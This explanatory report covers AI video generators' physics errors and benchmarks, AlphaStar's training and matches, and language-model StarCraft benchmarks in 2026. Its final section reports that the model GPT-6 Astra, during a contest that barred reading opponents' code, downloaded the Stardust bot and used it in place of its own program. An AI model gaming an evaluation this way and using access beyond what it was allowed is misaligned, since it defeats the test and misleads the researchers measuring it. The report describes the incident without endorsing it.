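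According to The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available*, the German company's model makes 20-second clips that can include several scenes and dialogue in more than 14 languages. Sand.ai launched MAGI-2 on November 24, 2026. It makes 30 seconds of 1080p video with dialogue, effects and music in one pass, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound*.

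| Date | System | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | Imagen Video (research) | 5 s | 1280 × 768 | No | Google |
| Feb 2024 | Sora (preview) | 60 s | 1080p | No | OpenAI |
| Dec 2024 | Sora (release) | 20 s | 1080p | No | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | 8 s | Up to 1080p | Yes | Google |
| Dec 2025 | Runway Gen-4.5 | 10 s | 720p | Not at launch | Runway |
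| 2026 | MiniMax H3 | 15 s | 768p; 2K with a closed add-on | Yes | The Decoder |
| 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 30 s | Not reported | Yes | The Decoder |
| 2026 | FLUX 3 Video | 20 s | Up to Full HD | Yes | The Decoder |
| 5 Nov 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 s | 720p; 4K by upscaling | Yes | Mediasat |
| 24 Nov 2026 | MAGI-2 | 30 s | 1080p | Yes | Faisal |

The 60-second figure from February 2024 comes from a preview in which OpenAI chose what to show, while most of the later rows describe products that anyone could buy. The shorter clips in those rows therefore don't show that video generation got worse. Products have clearly improved. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026), which summarises a November ranking, gives 15 to 30 seconds as the standard length and treats built-in sound as a basic expectation.

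### The errors developers admit

OpenAI said in 2024 that Sora mishandled basic interactions such as shattering glass, that eating didn't always change the food, and that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere. One demonstration showed pirate ships battling in a cup of coffee. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* points out that after the camera moved the cup's rim out of the frame, the rim came up out of the waves.

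Nearly two years later, Runway (2025) claimed "unprecedented physical accuracy" for Gen-4.5. *Runway's Gen-4.5 edges past Google and OpenAI in text-to-video benchmark* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the company also listed errors, which look similar to Sora's. A door can open before anyone pushes the handle, objects can vanish after something briefly hides them, and actions succeed too often, so that a badly aimed shot still goes in.

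Runway calls this last error a success bias. The training video is a likely cause, since people film and share more goals than misses. Effects that come before their causes may arise because a diffusion model works on the start and end of a clip at the same time, so nothing in the method requires the earlier frames to determine the later ones. The model has to learn the order of events from examples, just as it learns what a door looks like.

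When Google launched the first Gemini Omni Flash in 2026, it too claimed a better intuitive grasp of gravity, kinetic energy and fluids, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists complex motion, accurate lettering and consistency between edits as remaining problems. By November, the problems Google listed for version 1.2 were fast sports action, rapid script changes and complex physics.

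These lists are useful because companies have little reason to invent faults in their own products. But none of them includes error rates, so a model that fails in one clip out of two could have the same list as a model that fails in one out of fifty.

### What the standard video score misses

For years, researchers scored video generators with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which Unterthiner and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses the same formula as FID, so lower scores are better, but it takes its features from I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in short clips.

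FVD detects bad pictures much better than bad motion, even though its I3D network receives several frames at once. Ge and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* by distorting two sets of real videos. In one set they distorted every frame identically. In the other they varied the distortion from frame to frame, so objects also wobbled. They matched the quality of the individual frames, so a good measure of video should have given the wobbling set a much worse score, but FVD's score was often only slightly worse.

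The explanation is that I3D was trained to name actions, and a network can get far at that without using movement. A single frame with a pool in it, for example, is usually enough to recognise swimming. Ge and colleagues found that features from a network trained to fill in hidden parts of videos, without action labels, were more sensitive to motion.

FVD can also miss mistakes that develop over more than a fraction of a second, because researchers commonly compute it on 16 frames, or two-thirds of a second at 24 frames per second. If a cup disappears behind someone's arm and fails to reappear two seconds later, no 16-frame sample includes both the cup and the moment it should have returned. And because FVD compares whole collections of videos, it doesn't show which clip contains the mistake.

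### Testing for physics

*Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?* (2025) describes Physics-IQ, a benchmark that directly tests how well models predict physical events. Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 scenes, such as toppling dominoes, twice from each of three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment if it can't take video, and has to generate the other five seconds. Software then compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos, and measures how much their pixels differ.

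Because even real events don't repeat exactly, Motamed and colleagues set 100% at the level of agreement between the two real takes. The best model they tested, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5% when given video, while Sora scored 10.0% when given a single frame. Yet Sora's clips looked the most realistic. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time with Sora, where guessing would give 50%. Across the models, visual realism did not correlate with accurate physics.

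Later scores were much higher. Sand.ai reported 56.0% for MAGI-1 in 2025, but only 30.2% when the same model started from one image. The lower score makes sense because a single image of a ball in the air doesn't show which way it is moving. In early 2026 Yuan and colleagues reported 62.6% in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*. Their software explores several possible videos and uses a second network to favour the more physically plausible ones. Part of the recent progress therefore came without any change to the generator.

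An important weakness of Physics-IQ is that it rewards matching one particular outcome. A generator loses points if it makes dominoes fall a little late, or in a different but possible way. The score is good evidence of how well a model predicts, but it underrates a model whose videos are plausible without matching that outcome.

VBench-2.0 (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests plausibility more broadly. The original VBench measured qualities such as flicker, smooth motion and colour, and the leading models were already scoring above 80% overall. The new version covers 18 abilities in five groups: human bodies, control, creativity, physics and common sense. For many of these abilities, an AI model that can interpret video is used to answer questions about each clip, such as whether a material changed state as it should at the stated temperature. The four generators in the original study, including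 Sora and Kling 1.6, scored between 50% and 60% overall. Veo 3 later reached about 67%. Grading with an AI model makes the test cheap to run, but the model, like a human viewer, can miss a brief error.

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses human judges and focuses on actions, including sports. On its hard prompts, the best model both followed the prompt and kept to everyday physics in only 22% of clips. Clips violated conservation of mass and momentum especially often. This matches the weakness Google still reports for fast sport. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the 22% doesn't measure the models of late 2026.

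### Learned physics or imitated appearances

OpenAI argued in 2024 that scaling up video models is a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world. It cited abilities that nobody had built into Sora. Scenes kept their three-dimensional shape as the camera moved around them, a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas, and a man eating a burger left bite marks in it. When OpenAI introduced Sora 2, it said that simple object permanence had emerged from more training compute.

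Sceptics reply that a model could produce all of this by imitating similar videos. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires testing a model on situations unlike its training data, which is nearly impossible when that data includes much of the internet. Kang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* by training their own diffusion models on simulated balls and other simple shapes that obeyed exact laws of motion.

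Kang and colleagues' models predicted motion almost perfectly at speeds within the training range. Outside that range the errors were many times larger, and neither more data nor larger models fixed this. When the researchers left out a band of middle speeds, the models tended to make balls in that band move at one of the faster or slower speeds from training. In another test, which changed the usual pairing of colour and shape, the models often kept the colour and turned the object into the shape that had gone with it during training. A system that had learned the law of uniform motion should make neither error.

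But the same paper also contains evidence for OpenAI's side. In scenes that combined familiar objects in new ways, the share of physically abnormal videos fell from 67% to 10% as the number of training combinations rose from 6 to 60. The paper also tested small models in a very simple world, so their failures don't show what a commercial generator has learned.

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3, a commercial video generator, a starting image and an instruction for dozens of tasks it had no special training for. It produced plausible videos of objects floating and sinking, and it solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. It probably did not copy stored videos of the same mazes. But allowing ten attempts raises the score considerably, since a program with a one-in-seven chance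 of success on each independent attempt would score about the same. Mazes also test spatial planning more than physics.

Other research suggests that what a network learns about physics depends heavily on what it is trained to predict. Garrido and colleagues (2025) showed networks pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measured which of the two each network predicted worse. V-JEPA, a network from Meta that predicts abstract features of the missing parts of a video, picked out the impossible one 98% of the time on one test. A network that predicted pixels scored close to chance. The pixel network wasn't a modern video generator, so the comparison is indirect, but the results show that ordinary video contains enough information for a network to learn some physical regularities, though training on video doesn't guarantee that it will.

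Current generators seem to learn many local regularities, such as how water splashes or cloth folds, and apply them well to scenes similar to their training data. The evidence that they learn general laws is weak. This hardly matters for an advertisement, where a splash only has to look right, but it matters a great deal for robotics, which OpenAI's Sora researchers turned to after the app closed, according to Axios. A robot that practised in a simulator with Runway's success bias would learn that a badly aimed grasp usually works.

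## How AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II

In a standard game of StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, research or an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

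### What makes the game hard

Workers take time to earn back what a player spends on them, while soldiers are useful immediately. A player who buys only workers will get rich quickly but lose to an early attack, and a player whose early attack fails will fall behind. The right choice depends on what the opponent is doing, which is mostly hidden because players see enemy units only when their own units are nearby. They have to send scouts, remember what the scouts saw and guess the rest.

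The game also runs in real time, so the opponent keeps building while a player thinks. Games average about 11 minutes and involve thousands of actions. An AI that learns only from wins and losses has to work out which of those actions affected the result.

Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. With 50 units, there are 2⁵⁰ possible groups, or about 10¹⁵. AlphaStar chose target locations on a grid of 256 × 256 points, which brings the total to about 7 × 10¹⁹ before counting the several hundred types of action. Vinyals and colleagues put the full number at roughly 10²⁶ choices per step. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Atari games researchers often use to test learning programs have 18 choices per step.

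In their paper *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) reported that programs trained with standard learning methods reached novice level on small exercises taken from the game but made no significant progress on the full game.

### Learning from human games

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The network learned to predict a player's next action from what the player could see at that moment, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. It even produces each action in parts, with each part depending on the ones before it.

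The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, consisting of the first 20 units and buildings the player constructed and a list of everything that appeared later. This let one network learn many styles of play without blending them into an average. In games between two Protoss players, it at first won 87% of the time against the game's strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Further training on 16,000 games won by very strong players raised that to 96%.

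Imitation alone produced a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that ranked above 84% of human players. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the network plays games and training adjusts it according to the results. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A second part of the network estimates the result from the current position. If the estimate is 0.2 and AlphaStar wins, the result is 0.8 higher than estimated, and training makes the actions that led to the win more likely.

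During training, this estimator also received information about what the opponent could see. In one experiment, agents trained with that information won 82% of their games against a fixed group of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. AlphaStar doesn't need the estimator to play, so the extra information didn't reveal hidden units to it in real matches.

### Why plain self-play goes round in circles

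The simplest source of opponents is the agent itself, but training this way can go in circles, as rock-paper-scissors shows. Suppose an agent plays rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against this agent, paper wins 60% of the time and loses 20%, for an average score of +0.4. Rock scores 0 and scissors −0.4. Training therefore pushes the agent towards paper. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors becomes the best reply, and after that rock. Each new version beats the previous one, so a chart of those results would show steady progress, but after three switches the agent is mostly playing rock again.

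StarCraft has similar cycles, which DeepMind illustrates with three Protoss units. Immortals are strong against Stalkers, Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays, and Void Rays fly, so Immortals can't hit them.

One solution is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays against all its past versions. If those versions have played rock, paper and scissors equally often, every move scores 0 on average against them, so the agent gains nothing by favouring one. But this method wastes many games on opponents that the agent already beats. It also gives little weight to a rare strategy that beats the agent every time.

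AlphaStar's training therefore favoured difficult opponents. If x is the agent's win rate against a past version, the chance of choosing that version is proportional to:

(1 − x)ᵖ

If p = 2 and the agent beats three past versions 95%, 70% and 20% of the time, it would play about 0.3% of its games against the first, 12% against the second and 87% against the third.

Vinyals and colleagues compared these methods in shorter training runs. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and difficult past opponents. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. But the ratings barely reflected a weakness of plain self-play: the agent's win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged only 46%, compared with 71% with the mixture.

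### The league and its exploiters

Past versions of an agent may all share the same blind spot. The main addition in AlphaStar was a league that also contained agents trained to find such weaknesses:

- Main agents learn to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past members of the league, with more games against the difficult ones. The other 15% are mostly against older main agents they can no longer beat and exploiters that have beaten them.
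- Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that finds one joins the league as a permanent opponent, and training starts again from the network that imitates humans.
- League exploiters look for strategies that beat the entire league.

An exploiter only has to beat the main agent, so it can rely on a surprise attack that would fail against other opponents. The main agent then has to learn to stop that attack. DeepMind compares this to a player practising with friends who try to expose the player's flaws.

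In the shorter experiments, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and produced almost 900 saved opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the three types of agent greatly increase the computation needed.

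### Staying close to human strategies

Even a good league can't help an agent that never discovers a useful strategy. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it loses more often, so training discourages it from building them. To learn that aircraft can be useful, it would have to build the right things in the right order and then control them well, over thousands of steps, which would almost never happen through random trial and error.

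DeepMind used human games to keep such options available. Each agent started from the imitation network and, throughout training, received a penalty that grew as its action probabilities moved away from that network's. In some games, the main agents earned an extra reward for following a strategy drawn from a human game.

Human data greatly improved AlphaStar's play. In the shorter experiments, training without any human data gave a rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network gave 1,020, adding the penalty raised this to 1,400, and adding the strategy rewards raised it to 1,540. AlphaStar found its unusual ways to play while training kept pulling it back towards what people do.

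### Two professionals and a rematch

In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. TLO was a top Zerg player, but he played these matches as Protoss, which he played at Grandmaster level.

This early AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. It also saw the details of every visible unit at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map to see them. DeepMind then spent seven days training a prototype that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a single exhibition game.

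The camera was a handicap, but the sources don't show that it decided MaNa's win, and one game is weak evidence of how much it mattered. On DeepMind's internal scale, the version with the camera was almost as strong as the version without it. In a later test of networks trained only by imitation, adding the camera reduced the win rate against a built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

### Anonymous games on Battle.net

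The anonymous games in the 2019 *Nature* study were a much stricter test. AlphaStar played all three races on Battle.net, the matchmaking system of StarCraft's developer, Blizzard. It had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process and act on what it saw, and it usually waited about a third of a second between observations of the game.

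| Race | Rating | Share of ranked players below it | Wins in 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the highest of the game's seven leagues. The comparison group was about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, so roughly 60 people were rated higher than the Protoss agent and 220 higher than the Zerg agent.

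Thirty games is a small sample. By the study's rating formula, chance could plausibly move the Zerg rating by about 260 points in either direction. Even at the bottom of that range, AlphaStar would rank in the top 0.5%. The results are therefore much better evidence of very high skill than of an exact rank.

### Speed, surprise and the missing champion

Many people first objected that AlphaStar won by clicking faster and more accurately than a person can. In the matches against professionals, it averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent. But DeepMind later acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players'. The average doesn't show these bursts, and a few seconds of perfect control can decide a battle. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions, partly because the camera version did well in internal tests. Those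 tests were against other AI agents, so they are weaker evidence for this than games against people would be.

The objection is weaker against the final version. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute, slightly more than the 165 for human players, but its maximum was 587, compared with 1,814 for humans. Agents trained with half the allowed number of actions were almost as strong, and agents trained with no limit were weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that unlimited agents may spend more effort refining small battles than learning varied strategies.

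Accuracy is harder to equalise. AlphaStar could select any group of its units directly and target places outside the camera view more precisely than a person could. TLO thought its control was excellent but theoretically achievable by a human. His opinion is informed, but he advised DeepMind and co-authored the study.

Another objection is that AlphaStar played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study it for habits to exploit, as professionals often do. Battle.net rates people in much the same way, often under anonymous names, so the ratings are comparable, but the games didn't test AlphaStar against prepared opponents. DeepMind tested its robustness against 17 strategies played by other AI agents, and AlphaStar beat more of them as training went on. Yet MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses in the final version. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) also reports that AlphaStar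 built only four types of unit in its Zerg-versus-Zerg games, which a prepared opponent might have exploited.

Neither evaluation included a formal match against a world champion, and AlphaStar's win over MaNa under looser rules is not a substitute for one. To check their rating formula, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best rating. The final AlphaStar was therefore roughly as strong as a working professional. The evidence supports DeepMind's claim of Grandmaster level, but it is not enough to score a forecast about beating the best human.

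### What smaller teams could reproduce

Han and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, tried to reproduce AlphaStar with far less computation. Their agent, TStarBot-X, played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, without a camera restriction. A smaller copy of DeepMind's league failed because the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. They had to add exploiters that specialised in particular human strategies, along with hand-written rules such as which building to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. TStarBot-X then beat two players from Master, the second-highest league, 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1. One of the Grandmasters found it poor at handling several fights at once.

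Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, claimed that their program, StarCraft Commander, reached top human performance with about a tenth of AlphaStar's computation. It beat two professional champions 2–0 each in June 2020. It played only Terran against Terran on one map, again without a camera restriction. Earlier versions, which had trained for less time, lost one game to a Master and two to a Grandmaster in five-game tests. The program also discovered the unusual strategy of using large numbers of Vikings, a type of aircraft, on the ground, and some human players then adopted it.

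*AlphaStar Unplugged* tested how well a program could learn to play from recorded games alone. Mathieu and colleagues used 1.4 million human games and required each agent to play all three races. Their best agents beat a comparable version of AlphaStar's imitation network about 90% of the time. But the top agent's Elo rating was 1,578, compared with 2,968 for the final AlphaStar, which was trained with several orders of magnitude more computation. These methods produced competent play from human recordings but couldn't replace practice in the game.

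| System | What it played | Training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (final) | All races, four maps | 3,072 chip cores for 44 days | Han and colleagues |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg against Zerg, one map | 144 graphics chips for 57 days; generated game data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate | Han and colleagues |
| StarCraft Commander | Terran against Terran, one map | About 58 days; 1,000 games at once per agent, compared with 16,000 for AlphaStar | Wang and colleagues |
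| AlphaStar Unplugged | All races, ten maps | About 10 billion observations from recorded games | Mathieu and colleagues |

The savings in the second and third rows come partly from the narrower task, so they don't show that anyone could train the full AlphaStar for a tenth of the price.

### General methods and a specialised player

AlphaStar showed that a specialised system could handle hidden information, long plans and a huge number of possible actions in real time, without a programmer writing its strategy. Many researchers had doubted that learning alone would be enough. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the game has a clear winner, there were nearly a million human games to copy, and computers could run thousands of matches at once. Each agent in the January version had played up to 200 years of StarCraft.

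DeepMind fairly described its methods as general-purpose, since other researchers could apply much the same training to other games. But the player this training produced was specialized. When Blizzard changed the selection of maps shortly before the Battle.net test, DeepMind used only the four maps that AlphaStar already knew. StarCraft Commander generalized somewhat better, winning at least 96% of its games against built-in opponents on unfamiliar maps and against races it hadn't faced in reinforcement learning. However, those opponents are much weaker than a Grandmaster, and the tests were still limited to StarCraft.

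AlphaStar couldn't read a strategy guide or explain why it had built an aircraft. To learn another strategy game in the same way, it would have needed recordings of that game, a new way to summarise its strategies and another league. General language models can discuss StarCraft strategy and write programs, but they still play like beginners.

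## How general language models play StarCraft in 2026

In autumn 2026, whether AI could play StarCraft depended on what the test asked a model to do. In Brood War Bench, Swerdlow had models control the game themselves, and none got beyond beginner level. *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only to make plans, which a faster model carried out. This system beat the strongest built-in StarCraft II opponent that doesn't cheat. In StarSkirmish, McPheeters had each model write a program that played the game without further help. Nobody trained a network on StarCraft for these tests, whereas DeepMind had trained one for AlphaStar.

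| Test | The model's job | Opponents | Astra's result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brood War Bench | Give orders during the game | Other language models | 18 wins in 18 games at its best setting | Swerdlow |
| JEV-Star | Make plans for a faster model | StarCraft II's built-in opponent | 4 wins in 4 games at levels 5–7, a loss at level 8 | Ma and colleagues |
| StarSkirmish v0.2 | Write a program in one hour | Three of the strongest human-written programs | Won 7% of games | McPheeters |

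### Thinking while the game runs

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they reason at length before answering, but in a real-time game a good decision can come too late. At its highest listed effort, Astra made 12.6 actions per minute, or about one every five seconds. AlphaStar averaged 187 effective actions per minute as Protoss, although the two studies may count actions differently.

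The worst case was xAI's Grok 4.6. In one 43-minute game, it produced 11,138 tokens of reasoning but only six batches of commands, and it never built a combat unit. Five minutes into a game, Grok averaged 7.4 workers and 537 unspent minerals, compared with 14.7 workers and 241 unspent minerals for Astra. Older models tended to play as if the game were turn-based. Newer models took more account of the time they spent thinking, but sometimes made the same mistake.

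This made a simple trick effective. Astra and other OpenAI models often sent a Probe, a Protoss worker, across the map to attack the enemy's workers or buildings. The opposing model could spend dozens of seconds reasoning about this one Probe while the rest of its base stood idle.

Poor coordination was another weakness. The OpenAI models ran in Codex, the company's harness for coding agents, and often divided the game among several copies of themselves, with one managing the economy, another producing the army and a third controlling it. The copies communicated very little, so the one controlling the army often sent each new soldier to attack alone, unaware that the others were planning a larger army. Swerdlow found that Codex coordinated its attacks much better when he helped direct it, so part of the problem may be organisation rather than a lack of StarCraft knowledge.

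It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. Astra won 14 games at low effort, 16 at medium and 18 at the highest listed setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, won 12, 13 and 11 at the same settings. Swerdlow suggests that overthinking may explain why some lower settings did better, but a difference of one or two games is too small to show whether it does.

The 171 matches are consistent with a tournament in which 19 model settings each played every other setting once. If that was the format, Astra's three listed settings won 45 of their 48 games against the other 16 settings, which is strong evidence that Astra was the best model in the tournament. The results are weaker evidence that any one setting would always win, since a player with a true win rate of 85% would still win 18 games in a row about 5% of the time.

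### A slow planner and a fast controller

JEV-Star avoids much of the delay by dividing the work between two models. JEV, made by TypeSafe AI, picks one option from a list, typically in 0.42 seconds. Astra typically takes 27.6 seconds to return a plan, so it could make only about 28 decisions in a 13-minute game if it played alone at that speed.

The system works as follows:

1. Software converts the state of the game into a structured summary of resources, buildings, armies and visible enemies. It also lists the commands that are currently possible.
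2. JEV picks a command, at most once per second. Ordinary game code handles details such as where exactly to put a building.
3. About once a minute, and after important events, Astra reads a summary and its previous plan. It then sets targets for workers and bases, priorities for spending, and conditions for attacking or retreating.
4. The software gives the plan to JEV and enforces parts of it, for example by hiding cheaper purchases while the system saves for an expensive one.

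The last step matters because of how JEV played without a planner. In its only full game, against the easy level 2 opponent, it built 68 workers but stayed on one base until the 20-minute limit. A Nexus, the building that starts a new Protoss base, costs 400 minerals. JEV kept buying cheaper things, so its recorded balance never rose above 335 minerals and the software never offered it a Nexus. JEV also cancelled five attacks within two seconds of ordering them.

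With Astra's plans, the system won once at level 5, once at level 6 and twice at level 7, in 11 to 16 minutes of game time. In each win, it saved for a second base within the first three minutes. It never ordered an attack against the level 8 opponent, which has a vision advantage, and lost after about ten minutes.

Four wins is a very small sample. A system with a true win rate of 50% would win four games in a row about 6% of the time and both games at level 7 a quarter of the time. All the games were also Protoss against Zerg, on the same map and with a custom number of starting workers.

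It is also unclear how much Astra's planning contributed. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the same system with the planner switched off. Between the two versions, they also improved how the software described options and carried out commands. JEV alone chose to build 17 Sentries, a support unit, but the combined system's list of options never included them. The results therefore show only that the whole system, including its hand-written rules, can beat level 7.

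In the same paper, the system fought 105 small battles, three on each of 35 maps. It won only 7, compared with 3 for JEV alone, and destroyed an average of 38% of enemy units, compared with 17%. In these battles, the software paused the game until the models had chosen an action for every unit, so slow responses can't explain the losses.

While their weapons reloaded, ranged units often failed to move away from enemies that fight at close range. Ma and colleagues counted 930 decisions in which a unit was reloading, had such an enemy nearby and had room to move away. The unit moved away in only 63 of them and continued attacking in 794. Healing was also badly coordinated because each unit chose its target separately, so two healers could pick the same patient. The full-game wins probably owed more to a larger economy and army than to skilful fighting.

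### How far level 7 is from Grandmaster

When DeepMind announced AlphaStar in 2019, it rated the built-in "Elite" opponent, the strongest that doesn't cheat, at around gold level for a human player, which is four leagues below Grandmaster. AlphaStar beat this opponent in most games even when it had only learned to imitate people. So JEV-Star, with its two wins at level 7, is still far weaker than the final AlphaStar.

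The gold estimate is now only a rough guide because it refers to a much older version of StarCraft II than the one Ma and colleagues used (5.0.16). It isn't clear whether Blizzard has changed the opponent's strength since.

The level 7 wins are still an advance on earlier language-model results. TextStarCraft II, introduced in 2023, let language models play by turning the game into text and accepting high-level commands. Ma and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games at level 5 in this environment. In a separate study of prompts, GPT-3.5 reached level 6 but won only 8.33% of its games. The earlier systems differed from JEV-Star in game version and starting conditions, and they didn't use JEV, so the move from level 5 to level 7 reflects better system design as well as better models.

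Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued that existing benchmarks failed to capture the full context of the game, its range of actions and all three races, and they built SC2Arena to address this. Orak, another benchmark from 2025, includes StarCraft II among the 12 video games that language models have to play. JEV-Star reaches a higher difficulty level than the early TextStarCraft II experiments, but its full games still cover only one race and a limited set of high-level commands.

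### Writing a program in an hour

In StarSkirmish, a model writes a C++ program that plays the game, so the model doesn't have to make decisions in real time. It can think for minutes about how to respond to an early attack, and the program then reacts almost immediately during play. But the model has to anticipate the situations the program will face, because it can't intervene during the game.

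Each model starts with a program that only gathers minerals, the source code of three simple demonstration programs, and standard software for simulating fights and analysing maps. During the hour it can compile its program, play practice games and read reports on what happened. All games are Protoss against Protoss. Whatever is in the model's folder at the end of the hour becomes its entry, so a last-minute change can leave it with a program that doesn't run.

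In v0.2, each model wrote five programs, each in a separate run. Every program played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, or 1,170 games per model. Astra's 7% win rate is for its games against Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, or about 19 wins in 270 games.

These opponents are very strong for StarCraft programs. In a 2021 competition, Stardust won 95.63% of its 1,350 games and BananaBrain came second with 79.7%, according to results published by Memorial University. But Stardust's project page describes it as mostly optimised for tournaments between AI programs, so a win rate against it can't be converted into a league ranking among human players.

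McPheeters acknowledges that the one-hour limit contributes to Astra's low score. But the benchmark uses three maps, which makes it significantly easier than a real tournament for human-written programs.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early, while their own programs were still losing. Practising against strong opponents seems to help, but with only nine models it is hard to rule out that better models choose harder practice. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practising almost entirely against weaker programs.

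### Choosing a scoring system

The first version of StarSkirmish calculated Elo ratings from games among 62 programs, including 50 written by language models. A single rating per program is a problem if strategies beat one another in a circle, as they can in StarCraft. If a new model's programs lost to most opponents but reliably beat Astra's with one early attack, adding them to the tournament would lower Astra's rating even though Astra's programs hadn't changed.

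In v0.2, programs written by language models now all play the same 13 opponents instead of one another, and the score is the percentage of games won. McPheeters can therefore test a new model without replaying the other models' games. Scores from different years should also be easier to compare, as long as the opponents, harness and time limit stay the same.

The choice of opponents still affects what the score means. Three of the 13 are the demonstration programs, so a model that won every game against those and lost all the others would score 23. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 all scored between 37 and 39. If a model with a score of 38 won every game against the demonstration programs, it won about 19% of its games against the ten competitive human-written ones.

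Changing the harness between the two versions involved a different trade-off. A shared harness makes it easier to compare the models themselves. Each developer's own harness is closer to what customers use, but the score then also depends on the quality of that software.

Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. Gemini's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for Astra and 8 for Opus 5.5. If Gemini's scores follow a bell curve, its average is uncertain by roughly 3 or 4 points. Three models, including Gemini, scored between 37 and 39, so their order is practically meaningless. A benchmark that ran each model only once could easily have put Gemini well above or below the other two.

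### A weak match with general rankings

Astra led StarSkirmish v0.2 but tied for fourth among the same nine models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score that combines many tests. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, where 1 means they have the same order, around 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

McPheeters suggests that developers have tuned their models for the most popular benchmarks, which would make those scores a weaker guide to performance on less familiar tasks. In support of this, StarSkirmish scores still correlate with scores on two difficult programming tests that developers target less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder Full ranked near the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a popular coding benchmark, but near the bottom of StarSkirmish.

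That explanation is plausible, but nine models are too few to establish it. A rough 95% range for the correlation is −0.5 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be negative or strongly positive. Writing StarCraft programs may also require different skills from the average task in the index. The result is a good reason not to predict a model's StarCraft score from its general ranking, but weak evidence about why the two differ.

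### The copied program

According to Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft*, McPheeters also ran a longer contest called Hillclimb, in which Astra and Opus 5.5 improved their programs without a one-hour limit and worked up through five tiers of opponents. Bauer explains in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could practise against established programs but not read their source code. On October 2, 2026, Astra downloaded Stardust and began using it in place of its own program. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let the contest continue.

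As Playtech points out, there is no evidence that Astra had become frustrated, although several headlines said it had. Playtech also notes that copying a strong program is an effective way to win if the tools allow it.

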